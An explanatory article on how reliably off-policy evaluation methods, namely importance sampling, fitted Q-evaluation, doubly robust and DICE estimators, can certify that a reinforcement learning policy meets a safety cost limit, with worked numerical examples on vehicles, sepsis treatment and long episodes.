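# How reliable is off-policy evaluation for judging whether a learned policy will satisfy safety constraints?

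## What must a safety check before deployment show?

Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate how a decision rule would behave, based on data recorded while other rules were in control. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from numerical feedback. It matters most in fields such as medicine, driving and robotics, where trying an untested rule could hurt someone or break something. In these fields, an off-policy estimate is often the only quantitative evidence about a new rule before its first run, and engineers may have to rely on it to judge whether the rule will respect a safety limit.

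At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the world is in some state, the decision-maker takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs as examples of states, and a motor command or a choice of treatment as examples of actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). Each step yields a reward, a number that measures progress towards the goal. In safety problems, each step also yields a cost, which is positive when something unsafe happens and zero otherwise. An episode is one run from beginning to end, and the horizon is the number of decisions in it.

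A small example is the sepsis treatment simulator used in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021). The state consists of a patient's diabetes status, heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. There are eight actions, one for each combination of giving or withholding antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. An episode lasts at most 20 decisions and ends with a reward of +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies.

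Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The program acts, observes the result and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead learns a policy only from a fixed dataset of past steps, each listing a state, an action, the reward and the next state (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022, *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*). For safety problems, the records also list the cost. The policy that was in control during the recording is the behaviour policy. In a hospital, it would be the combined habits of many doctors, and nobody may be able to write it down. The new policy being evaluated is the target policy. Off-policy evaluation has to estimate what would have happened under the target policy from data recorded under the behaviour policy.

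### The constrained problem

The standard model for decisions under a safety limit is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. Write J_R(π) for the reward that policy π collects in an episode on average, and J_C(π) for its average total cost. The problem is then:

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

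where d is the cost limit. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the offline version in just this form, with a static dataset from an unknown behaviour policy as the only source of information.

The limit is seldom zero. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studies tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots, in which an episode runs for up to 1,000 steps and the limit is 25. In the running tasks, each step above a set speed adds 1 to the total counted against that limit. A robot may therefore exceed the set speed on an average of 25 steps per episode and still count as safe.

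Even an exact cost estimate can mislead if it is discounted and the limit d is not. Many algorithms discount costs by multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that later costs count less. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 1 every twentieth step for 1,000 steps. The undiscounted total is 50, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted total is only about 5. Comparing that 5 with a limit of 25 meant for undiscounted totals would pass a policy at twice the limit. This mistake is a real risk because the implementations that Tetteh and Fleming tested learn from discounted costs, while the final evaluation adds up undiscounted ones.

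### Two ways to be wrong

Before deployment, an evaluator estimates the target policy's expected cost from the dataset, accepting the policy if the estimate is at most the limit d and rejecting it otherwise. If the evaluator rejects a policy whose true cost is within the limit, the old policy stays in place and the benefit of the new one is lost. Most people would consider it worse to accept a policy whose true cost exceeds the limit, because that error becomes apparent only once the policy is running and unsafe events have begun. But a check that rejected every policy would never make this second error, so a low rate of false acceptance means little without knowing how many safe policies the check rejected.

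The rates of the two kinds of wrong verdict can't be inferred from the overall accuracy of the estimates. If the cost limit is 25, an estimate of 15 for a policy whose true cost is 5 is off by 10 but still gives the right verdict, while an estimate of 24 for a policy whose true cost is 26 is off by only 2 and gives the wrong one. *SCOPE-RL* (Kiyohara, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023), a software library for off-policy evaluation, therefore lists Type I and Type II error rates, the statistical terms for these two rates, separately from squared error and ranking quality.

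They also call it imprudent to choose a policy for production on off-policy estimates alone. They describe the usual practice as using the estimates to discard weak candidates, then comparing the rest in live trials. This works well for a recommender system, but when a policy must satisfy a safety limit, the live trial is itself the hazard because it requires running the policy.

A safety check can accept a policy, reject it, or leave the decision open. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) describes a "gated deployment" in which the operator releases a new policy once the data show that it is no worse than the current one, and discards it once they show that it is no better. Until then, the question stays open. The same scheme works for a cost limit d. The operator accepts the policy if every plausible value of its cost lies below d, rejects it if every plausible value lies above d, and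 otherwise treats the result as inconclusive.

### Ranking, level and certificate

How accurate an estimate must be depends on its use. Users often only want to pick the best of several policies, which requires only that the estimates rank them correctly. Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies in their sepsis simulator and scored each with several off-policy methods. Because their aim was selection, they left out squared error and reported rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimated order matches the true one and −1 when it is exactly reversed. One method, which learns a model of the patient and simulates the policy in it, scored nearly every policy close to 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, consistently below the true value, but its rank correlation was 0.66. Its scores were usable for comparing policies even though they were wrong about how good each policy was.

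Checking a cost limit requires an accurate estimate of the policy's actual cost. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which presents an algorithm for offline learning under a cost limit, argues that errors in estimated reward may be tolerable as long as the better action still ranks higher, because the learner uses those estimates only to choose between actions. But a constraint compares the estimated cost with a fixed number, so an error in the estimate can directly change whether the policy appears to satisfy the constraint.

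Suppose three policies have true expected costs of 20, 28 and 35, the limit is 25, and an estimator returns 10, 14 and 18. The rank correlation is 1. But all three estimates are below 25, so all three policies pass, even though two are unsafe. The unsafe policies have normalised costs (true cost divided by the limit) of 1.12 and 1.4. An estimator that returned 40, 56 and 70 would rank the policies just as well but reject all three, including the safe one.

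Either estimator is adequate for choosing the lowest-cost policy of the three. But the constrained problem asks for the highest reward among the policies that pass, and reward often rises with cost. For example, a robot that moves faster completes more tasks but also collides with more objects. When reward rises with cost, the rule selects the policy whose true cost is 35. The evaluator cannot fix the check by halving the limit, because they would need the true costs to know that the estimates are half as large.

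The same error can also do damage during learning. Many constrained algorithms maximise reward minus λ times cost, and raise the weight λ whenever the estimated cost is above the limit. If the estimates are half the true cost, λ stops rising once the true cost falls to twice the limit. Lee and colleagues were also right to say only "may" about reward. Once reward and cost are combined, a distortion that keeps the order of the rewards but shrinks some gaps more than others can change which action scores highest.

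Even a good estimate of a policy's cost comes from a limited sample, and an estimate of 23 under a limit of 25 might easily have been 27 with different data. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) argue in *Bootstrapping with Models* that before a robot runs a policy, one should require a lower bound on its value that is correct with a confidence fixed in advance, not just a high predicted value. For cost, the check needs an upper bound U, computed from the data, that is at or above the true cost with probability at least 1 − δ. The check accepts the policy only if U ≤ d, where d is the limit. If the assumptions behind the bound hold, it accepts an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) sets up such a test for a safety constraint, using episodes from the previously deployed policy.

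Steier requires someone to certify, with quantified confidence, that a policy learned from hospital records improves on the status quo. A policy can meet that requirement and still exceed a safety limit. For example, if the behaviour policy has an average cost of 40 and the limit is 25, a target policy with an average cost of 30 is a clear improvement but still violates the limit.

### Limits on the average, on bad episodes and on every state

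So far, "safe" has meant that average cost is within the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Limiting average cost is only one of them, but five of the six offline methods in the survey's overview use it. Part of its appeal is that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same algorithms and estimators apply.

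A policy's average cost is a poor guide to its cost in any single episode. A policy that incurs a cost of 10 in every episode has the same average as one that incurs no cost in 99 of every 100 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the other. In the running tasks, where the cost per step is at most 1, a total of 1,000 would mean a violation at every step of the episode.

| Requirement | Cost 10 in every episode | Cost 1,000 in one episode of 100 |
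|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | met (10) | met (10) |
| Worst tenth of episodes averages at most 25 | met (10) | broken (100) |
| At most 0.5% of episodes cost more than 25 | met (0%) | broken (1%) |
| At most 5% of episodes contain any unsafe event | broken (100%) | met (1%) |
| No unsafe event in any state | broken | broken |

Neither policy is safer under every definition of safety. If the cost stands for brief speeding, most people would prefer the test in the second or third row. If each unsafe event is a collision with a person, the policy that has collisions in every episode is plainly worse, and the average doesn't show that either.

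Tetteh and Fleming measured how far the cost of the worst episodes exceeds the mean in practice. They ran policies from five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, with 100 episodes for each training run, and compared the mean cost with the average over the worst ten episodes. On one task, constrained policy optimization had a mean cost of 19, within the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. This is the only clear case in their comparison of a policy that is safe on average and unsafe in the tail. The other eight combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the limit on average, and their worst tenths averaged between 110 and 455. Constrained policy optimization did very little of the task on which it met the limit, with a return of 2.9, while three of the other algorithms had returns of about 25.

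Robot specifications often limit the probability of a bad episode, for instance by requiring that the chance of any collision stay below a given level. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a requirement is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost, although a suitable cost limit can imply it. This is because, as Wachi and colleagues set out, the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. Holding the expected number to 0.01 per episode therefore guarantees that the probability of an unsafe episode is at most 1%. But this limit can also reject policies that meet the 1% requirement. A policy that takes 50 unsafe steps in one episode out of 1,000, and none in the rest, has a failure probability of 0.1% but an expected count of 0.05, five times the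 limit.

An evaluator can also estimate the probability of an unsafe episode directly, by marking each episode 1 if it contains an unsafe step and 0 if not, and estimating the average mark. Kiyohara and colleagues include estimators for the whole distribution of episode totals, which let the user calculate tail averages. They justify this with the example of self-driving cars, where catastrophic accidents matter even at probabilities below 0.1%.

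The strictest requirement is a rule that must hold in every state the policy visits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) expresses it with a function h(s) that is positive in unsafe states and zero or less in safe ones. Since costs cannot be negative, such a rule limits expected cost to exactly zero. No finite number of episodes can show that the expected cost is zero rather than very small. If one episode in 3,000 contained a violation, a run of 1,000 episodes would still contain none about seven times in ten.

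## How is a policy's cost estimated from another policy's data?

For example, a delivery vehicle might decide once per trip whether to drive fast or slow. In 100 logged trips, the behaviour policy chose fast 20 times, with 6 accidents, and slow 80 times, with 4 accidents. Each accident costs 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.20 per trip. The target policy would choose fast with probability 0.8.

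The behaviour policy had 10 accidents in 100 trips, so its cost is 0.10, half the limit. The target policy's cost is likely to be higher, because the behaviour policy mostly drove slowly. The target policy would drive fast four times as often, and 30% of the fast trips in the log ended in an accident.

Importance sampling corrects for this by reweighting each recorded trip by how much likelier the target policy was to take its action. A fast trip gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a slow trip gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the estimated cost is:

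(6 × 4 + 4 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.25

The direct method instead estimates the average cost of each action, then combines these averages using the target policy's probabilities:

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25

Either way, the target policy fails.

If the fast trips had contained 4 accidents instead of 6, both estimates would have been 0.17 and the policy would have passed. Each fast accident adds 0.04 to the estimate, compared with only 0.0025 for each slow one. Chance often produces a difference of two fast accidents. If the true accident rate of fast trips is 0.30, 20 fast trips will have 4 or fewer accidents about 24% of the time.

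### What the log must satisfy

Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022), in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, state three assumptions behind both calculations. One is coverage, which means that the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy might take. If it had never driven fast, the weight of a fast trip would be 0.8/0, and the direct method would have no fast trips to average. A regression on speed could still extrapolate from slower trips, which is why direct methods can work with weaker coverage, but the estimate would then depend on the regression being right at speeds missing from the data.

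Another assumption is that the cost of a trip depends only on the action taken on that trip. This assumption would fail if fast vehicles also made other vehicles' trips more dangerous.

The remaining assumption is that no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the cost. Suppose the log came from human drivers who drove fast only on dry roads, but it doesn't record the weather. The accident rate of 0.30 then applies to fast driving on dry roads, while the target policy would also drive fast on wet ones. Its true cost could be well above 0.25, and the error couldn't be detected from the log. This problem wouldn't arise if a program chose the speed at random, with probabilities that depended only on recorded information.

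### Known and estimated probabilities

The two methods agree exactly in the example because the weights use the observed share of fast trips, 20 in 100. If a program had instead chosen fast trips with a known probability of 0.25, and happened to choose them only 20 times, the weights would be 3.2 and 0.267. Importance sampling would then give 0.203, barely above the limit, while the direct method would still give 0.25.

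When the probabilities are known, importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates average out to the true cost over many logs. But this log has too few fast trips, and the basic estimate doesn't correct for that. Weighted importance sampling partly corrects for it by dividing by the sum of the weights (85.3 here) instead of the number of trips, which gives 0.24.

Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a bias that shrinks with more episodes. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) explain in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that with a single episode, the weight is divided by itself, so the estimate is the recorded outcome, which on average equals the behaviour policy's value. As the log grows, the average estimate moves towards the target policy's value. A small log from a cautious behaviour policy therefore tends to make a riskier target policy look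 too safe.

The behaviour policy's probabilities are often unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate them. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, did this for a music recommender by training a neural network to predict which track the old system would play next. They note that using estimated probabilities makes importance sampling biased. But Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the result can be more accurate than with the true probabilities. In the example, using the observed share of 0.20 compensates for the shortage of fast trips, while using the true probability of 0.25 does not.

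### Importance sampling over several decisions

Most safety problems involve a sequence of decisions, and early actions affect which states come later. Suppose the vehicle now chooses its speed twice per trip, and between the two choices it meets either crowded or clear traffic. An accident is a scrape that adds 1 to the cost without ending the trip. At both decisions, the behaviour policy chooses fast with probability 0.2 and the target policy does so with probability 0.8. The cost limit for the whole trip is 0.40.

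| State | Action | Times recorded | Accidents | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | fast | 20 | 6 | crowded 10, clear 10 |
| Start | slow | 80 | 4 | crowded 20, clear 60 |
| Crowded | fast | 6 | 3 | end of trip |
| Crowded | slow | 24 | 0 | end of trip |
| Clear | fast | 14 | 0 | end of trip |
| Clear | slow | 56 | 0 | end of trip |

The recorded cost is 13 accidents in 100 trips, or 0.13 per trip.

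The probability of a whole episode is a product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and the changes of state that followed them. The starting state and the changes of state have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel when one divides the episode's probability under the target policy by its probability under the behaviour policy. Only the actions remain. Write μ for the behaviour policy, π for the target policy, and W_t for the product of the ratios π(a|s)/μ(a|s) over the first t decisions. With n episodes of H decisions, the whole-episode estimate is:

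Ĵ_C = (1/n) Σ_episodes W_H × (c_1 + … + c_H)

Here c_t is the cost at decision t. This method needs no model of traffic, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which features of the traffic matter, provided the action probabilities are right. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that importance sampling does not use states and treats the data as an ever-branching tree of action sequences. It therefore also works when the recorded observations do not capture the full state.

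The whole-episode version adds unnecessary noise, because it weights early costs by later actions. Suppose the vehicle drives fast at the start and has an accident. If it then drives fast again, the accident counts 16 times, and if it then drives slow, the accident counts once. But the second choice cannot have affected an accident that had already happened. Per-decision importance sampling weights each cost only by the actions up to that point:

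Ĵ_C = (1/n) Σ_episodes (W_1 c_1 + … + W_H c_H)

The first accident now counts 4 times, whatever happens next. This doesn't change the average estimate, because the ratios of later actions average 1 under the behaviour policy. A weighted version divides the costs at each decision t by the sum of the weights W_t instead of by n. Jiang and Li (2016) describe it in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* as the most practical estimator in this family. Matveev and colleagues chose the unweighted version because their listening sessions had different lengths, so dividing by the sum of the weights would have weighted steps unevenly.

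In the two-decision log, the ten accidents at the start contribute 0.25, as before. The contribution of the three accidents in crowded traffic depends on whether the vehicle had started fast or slow. Suppose that, of the six trips on which it drove fast in a crowd, it had started fast on two (weight 4 × 4 = 16) and slow on four (weight 0.25 × 4 = 1). If one accident happened after a fast start and two after a slow start, they contribute (16 + 2)/100 = 0.18, and the total is 0.43. If all three happened after slow starts, the total is 0.28 and the policy passes. If two happened after fast starts, the total is 0.58. With more decisions, the weights become even more uneven.

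### Fitted Q-evaluation

If the state records everything that matters for the future, how the vehicle got into the crowd should make no difference. Fitted Q-evaluation uses this assumption to learn a function Q(s,a), the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following the target policy. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced the method to check cost limits when learning from fixed data.

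The method starts with a guess Q_0, often zero everywhere, and improves it by repeated regression. In round k, each recorded step (s, a, c, s′), where s′ is the next state, gets a target value:

y = c + γ Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q_{k−1}(s′, a′)

The regression then finds the function Q_k that best predicts y from s and a. The cost c and the next state s′ come from the log, but the formula uses the actions that the target policy would take in s′ rather than the action the vehicle took. The method can therefore evaluate the target policy without reweighting the data or knowing the behaviour policy's probabilities.

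In the example there is no discounting, so γ = 1. In the first round Q_0 is zero, so the regression just learns the average cost of each step: 0.30 for fast at the start, 0.05 for slow at the start, 0.50 for fast in a crowd and zero for the rest. In the second round, a step that led to crowded traffic has 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40 added to its recorded cost, and a step that led to clear traffic has nothing added. Half of the fast starts led to a crowd, and a quarter of the slow ones did, so:

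Q(start, fast) = 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50

Q(start, slow) = 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.15

The target policy's expected cost is then 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.43, which is over the limit. The result is the same no matter how the three accidents in crowded traffic are split between fast and slow starts.

The regression's estimates are more stable, but they can be biased. With a handful of states, the regression can store a separate number for each state and action. In large problems it has to choose a function from a limited class, such as those a given neural network can represent. Suppose the class can't distinguish crowded from clear traffic. The regression then combines the two for the second decision, which gives 3 accidents in 20 fast choices, a rate of 0.15, and the estimated total falls to 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.37. The policy now passes, and collecting a million more trips would not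 correct the error. Importance sampling doesn't have this problem, because it never estimates a cost for each state.

The function class must contain more than the true Q. Each round of regression fits targets built from the previous round's function, so the class must also be able to represent these targets, a condition called Bellman completeness. In *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019) warn that repeated regression can diverge without this condition. In *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) trace the instability to a mismatch between the states that are common in the data, where the regression keeps its errors small, and the states that the target policy visits, where the calculation needs them to be small.

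Le and colleagues prove a bound on the error for discounted costs. After enough rounds, it is approximately:

√γ / (1−γ)^{3/2} × √β × (2e + ε)

Here β measures how far the visited states can drift from those in the data (1 means no drift), e is the worst error the function class makes in representing a target, and ε is an allowance for sampling error that shrinks with more data. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is about 1,000, so even with no drift and a perfect function class, an ε of 0.01 allows an error of about 10 in the discounted cost. The actual error may be far smaller. The bound is hard to use for a particular policy because nobody can measure e in general. Jiang and Li consider it a serious weakness of all regression estimates that their bias is hard to quantify from data.

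### Simulation in a learned model

Another direct method is to learn a model of the environment. The evaluator uses the log to estimate the probability of each next state and the average cost of each action, then runs the target policy in the resulting simulator. In the example, the estimated probability of meeting a crowd would be 0.5 after a fast start and 0.25 after a slow start. Under the target policy, the vehicle would meet a crowd on 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 45% of simulated trips. It would drive fast through 80% of those crowds and have an accident in half of those cases, adding 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.18 to the cost of 0.25 from the start, for a total of 0.43, as before.

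The methods agree because, as Jiang and Xie note, the model-based estimate is a special case of fitted Q-evaluation when a table holds a separate entry for every state and action. They differ when they have to generalise. A model must predict the whole next state, perhaps a camera image or a patient's full set of vital signs, while fitted Q-evaluation needs to predict only the expected future cost. But the model can simulate complete episodes, so the evaluator can also count how many exceed a given cost, which an average doesn't reveal.

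A learned model doesn't require the behaviour policy's action probabilities either. Its estimates usually vary little from one log to the next, but any error in the model carries over to them. Matveev and colleagues trained such a model to simulate how listeners respond to recommended tracks. They warn that it learns from data gathered by the old policy, which may cover situations that are barely relevant to the new one.

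### Doubly robust estimates

Importance sampling has little or no bias but varies a lot, and direct methods have the opposite problem. Thomas and Brunskill point out that an estimator's mean squared error is the sum of its variance and its squared bias, so accepting a little of one can be worthwhile if it greatly reduces the other. Doubly robust estimators start from a direct estimate and use importance weights to correct its mistakes. For one decision, the formula is:

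Ĵ_C = (1/n) Σ_episodes [ V̂(s) + W × (c − Q̂(s,a)) ]

Here Q̂ is the direct estimate of an action's cost, and V̂(s) is its average over the target policy's actions. The term in round brackets is the difference between the recorded and predicted costs. If the predictions are good, these differences average nearly zero, so the weighted correction is small. If the predictions are bad but the weights are right, the weighted differences remove the bias.

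In the original one-decision example, suppose the model wrongly predicts an accident rate of 0.10 for both speeds. Used alone, it would put the target policy's cost at 0.10. Or suppose the evaluator wrongly believes that the behaviour policy drove fast half the time. Importance sampling alone would then give 0.11. The doubly robust estimates are:

| | Correct probabilities (fast 0.2) | Wrong probabilities (fast 0.5) |
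|---|---|---|
| Correct model (0.30 and 0.05) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong model (0.10 for both) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The estimate is correct if either the probabilities or Q̂ is correct. If both are wrong, the estimate here falls below the limit of 0.20 and the policy passes. The bias formula that Matveev and colleagues use has the same structure. At each step, it multiplies an error in the probabilities by an error in Q̂, so the bias is zero if either is right.

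Over several decisions, the same correction applies at each step:

Ĵ_C = (1/n) Σ_episodes [ V̂(s_1) + Σ_t W_t (c_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t,a_t)) ]

This is the undiscounted form, with V̂ equal to zero after the last decision. It still contains the products W_t, so it keeps much of the noise of importance sampling. Jiang and Li prove that a good Q̂ removes the variance from the random choice of actions, but not the variance from random costs and changes of state. In the two-decision example, the correction doesn't help at all if two of the three accidents in crowded traffic followed fast starts. The doubly robust estimate is then 0.58, the same as per-decision importance sampling gave, even though Q̂ on its own gives 0.43. To reduce the variance, Thomas and Brunskill proposed a weighted version, which adds a small bias.

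### Distribution correction and the flow condition

Distribution correction estimation (DICE) also reweights recorded costs, but it weights each state and action by how often the target policy visits them, not by the sequence of actions that led there. The weight is:

w(s,a) = (visits to s and a under the target policy) / (visits to s and a in the data)

In the example, the target policy meets a crowd on 45% of trips and drives fast in 80% of those, so it drives fast in a crowd on 36% of trips. The data contain this on 6% of trips, so the weight is 6. At the start the weights are 4 and 0.25, as before. The estimated cost is:

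(6 × 4 + 4 × 0.25 + 3 × 6) / 100 = 0.43

Importance sampling gave the six fast choices in crowded traffic weights of 16, 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which average 6. The visit weight replaces each of these with the average, so the estimate no longer depends on which of the six choices had the accidents.

The difficulty is that nobody has observed the target policy's visits. DICE methods find the weights from a condition that true visit frequencies must satisfy. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, describe it as a conservation of flow. If d(s,a) is the discounted share of the target policy's time spent in state s taking action a, then for every state s′:

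Σ_a d(s′,a) = (1−γ) p_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) P(s′|s,a)

The left side is the total time spent in s′. The right side adds the episodes that start in s′, with probability p_0, to the arrivals from other states. P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. In each state s, the fraction of time spent on action a must also equal π(a|s). The example has no discounting, so the vehicle must be in crowded traffic exactly as often as it arrives there.

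The flow condition makes the weights valid because of how Q is built. The average cost of a step equals Q(s,a) minus γ times the average of V(s′), the expected cost still to come from the next state. When the estimator adds up weighted costs, each step therefore contributes its own Q and subtracts the future cost of the state it leads to. If weighted visits to each state match weighted arrivals, the amount subtracted on the way into a state cancels against the amount added when the vehicle acts there. Only the value at the start is left, and that is the target policy's expected cost. In the example:

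0.43 (start) − 0.18 (entering the crowd) + 0.18 (acting in the crowd) = 0.43

Suppose the weights corrected only the choice of action, using 4 for fast and 0.25 for slow at both decisions. In the weighted log, the vehicle would then arrive in a crowd on 45% of trips but act in one on only 30%. The last term would fall from 0.18 to 0.12, lowering the estimate to 0.37, and the policy would pass.

This error occurs in DICE variants that drop part of the gradient during training to make learning more stable. In *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) prove that the resulting weights correct the actions in each state but violate the flow condition, so the weighted cost is no longer a valid estimate. When they added a step that restores the condition, the typical error in policies' estimated returns fell from 91 to 21, from 88 to 26 and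 from 112 to 9 on three simulated walking and running robots. These are errors in reward, but the same weights are also used to estimate cost.

State transitions are known only through samples, so the methods check the flow condition indirectly. Uehara, Huang and Jiang search for weights that balance the two sides of the condition for every function in a chosen test class. They show that, with unlimited data, the error in the estimate is at most the largest remaining imbalance, provided that the true Q is in the test class or is a weighted average of its members. The method needs suitable function classes for both the weights and the tests, but not the behaviour policy's probabilities.

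DualDICE instead estimates the weights by minimisation. For any positive m, the expression ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. If m is how often a state and action occur in the data and n is how often the target policy visits them, the minimiser is exactly the weight. n is unknown, but a change of variables based on the flow of visits turns the term containing it into one that involves only starting states, which the evaluator can sample. DualDICE works only when γ is below 1, while *GenDICE* (2020) also covers the undiscounted case, which matters when the cost limit applies to a plain count of unsafe events.

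All these methods need the data to contain every state-action pair that the target policy would reach, though not every sequence of pairs. The method of van der Laan and Kallus applies the flow equation repeatedly, much as fitted Q-evaluation applies its regression, and requires only that the function class contain the true weights. When the data lack some of the pairs, a variant counts visits only up to the first missing pair. For rewards that are never negative, this gives a cautious underestimate of the policy's value. For costs, the same calculation leaves out everything that happens after the policy reaches a missing pair, so it gives a lower bound on cost, which can justify rejecting a policy but not accepting one.

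## Why do long episodes and rare accidents make estimates unstable?

In the two-decision vehicle example, an accident in crowded traffic counted 16 times after a fast start and only once after a slow one. Each additional decision multiplies the weights again, so they soon become far more uneven.

Suppose there are two actions at every step. The behaviour policy chooses the first with probability 0.6, and the target policy chooses it with probability 0.9. The ratio for one step is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 after the first action and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 after the second. Under the behaviour policy, the ratio and its square have these averages:

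0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1

0.6 × 1.5² + 0.4 × 0.25² = 1.375

The choices at different steps are independent here, so the average of a product is the product of the averages. After H steps, the weight still averages 1, but its square averages 1.375^H, so its variance is 1.375^H − 1. The variance is 0.375 after one step, 23 after ten and about 583 after twenty. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this exponential growth the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*.

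The effective sample size is the number of episodes from the target policy that would be as informative as the reweighted data. If the weights are largely unrelated to the costs, it is roughly the number of recorded episodes divided by the mean squared weight. Over 20 steps the mean squared weight is about 584, so 10,000 recorded episodes are about as informative as 17 from the target policy. Over 50 steps it is about 8 million, and the effective sample size falls to about a thousandth of an episode.

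The table gives the effective size of 10,000 episodes for three target policies, which choose the first action with probability 0.62, 0.7 or 0.9.

| Decisions per episode | Target 0.62 | Target 0.7 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9,700 | 4,400 | 17 |
| 50 | 9,200 | 1,300 | 0.001 |
| 200 | 7,200 | 3 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,900 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

An episode in Safety-Gymnasium can run for 1,000 steps. At that length, off-policy evaluation can't reliably assess even a target policy that chooses the first action 70% of the time when the behavior policy chooses it 60% of the time.

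Per-decision importance sampling helps with early costs, because a cost at step 5 is multiplied by only five ratios. Costs near the end are still multiplied by nearly all of them. Strong discounting would shrink those late terms. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that the variance of the per-decision estimate grows no faster than the square of the horizon if the discount factor γ times the largest one-step ratio is at most 1. With a largest ratio of 1.5, γ would have to be 0.67 or lower, which would discount a cost ten steps ahead to less than 2% of its size.

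### Why the typical estimate is too low

Suppose the first action is to keep driving and the second is to take a break, and an accident with a cost of 1 occurs if and only if a vehicle takes no break in 20 decisions. The target policy takes no break in 0.9^20, or 12%, of its episodes, so its true expected cost is 0.12. The behaviour policy takes no break in only about one episode in 27,000, and each such episode has a weight of 1.5^20, or 3,325.

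A log of 10,000 episodes contains none of these accidents 69% of the time, which gives an estimated cost of zero. It contains exactly one 25% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.33, and two or more 5% of the time, which gives 0.67 or higher. These estimates average 0.12, so the estimator is unbiased. But if the limit is 0.10, this unsafe policy passes in 69% of logs. Dividing by the sum of the weights still gives an estimate of zero for a log with no accidents.

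Occasionally the estimate is far too high instead. Four accidents in the log would put the estimated probability of an accident at 1.33. In their experiments, Jiang and Li cropped estimates that fell outside the possible range, because the estimates were so skewed that getting significant results would otherwise have taken too many simulations.

The skew is general, though the accident in this example is an extreme case. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that, under mild conditions, an episode's weight tends to zero with probability 1 as the episode gets longer. The average weight stays at 1 because increasingly rare episodes have increasingly large weights. The rate depends on the average logarithm of the one-step ratio, which here is 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.25 = −0.31. A typical weight therefore shrinks by about 27% per step and is about two ten-millionths after 50 steps.

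In more than half of all logs of 10,000 such 50-step episodes, no episode contains the first action more than 42 times, although the target policy takes it more than 42 times in 88% of its episodes. In those logs, the weights average only 0.12, so if every episode had the same cost, the basic estimate would be about an eighth of the true value. Dividing by the sum of the weights would correct the estimate in this equal-cost case. When costs differ between episodes, however, the weighted estimate depends mainly on the recorded episodes that most resemble the target policy's behavior, and even these may be unlike its typical episodes.

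When a reward is never negative, an estimate too close to zero makes a good policy look poor, so the operator misses an improvement. The same error in estimating a cost makes a dangerous policy look safe.

*Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill) gives an example in which episodes last either 2 or 80 steps, with equal probability. One policy collects reward mainly in the long episodes and has a true value of about 39.5, but its median importance sampling estimate over 100 simulations was 0.010 because the long episodes had almost no weight. A much worse policy, with a true value of about 1.4, had a median estimate of 0.98. If those rewards were costs, an evaluator seeking the lower cost would usually have chosen the policy that cost about 28 times more. In another example, with 200-step episodes, the basic estimator ranked the worse of two policies higher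 about 60% of the time, and the weighted version did so about 95% of the time.

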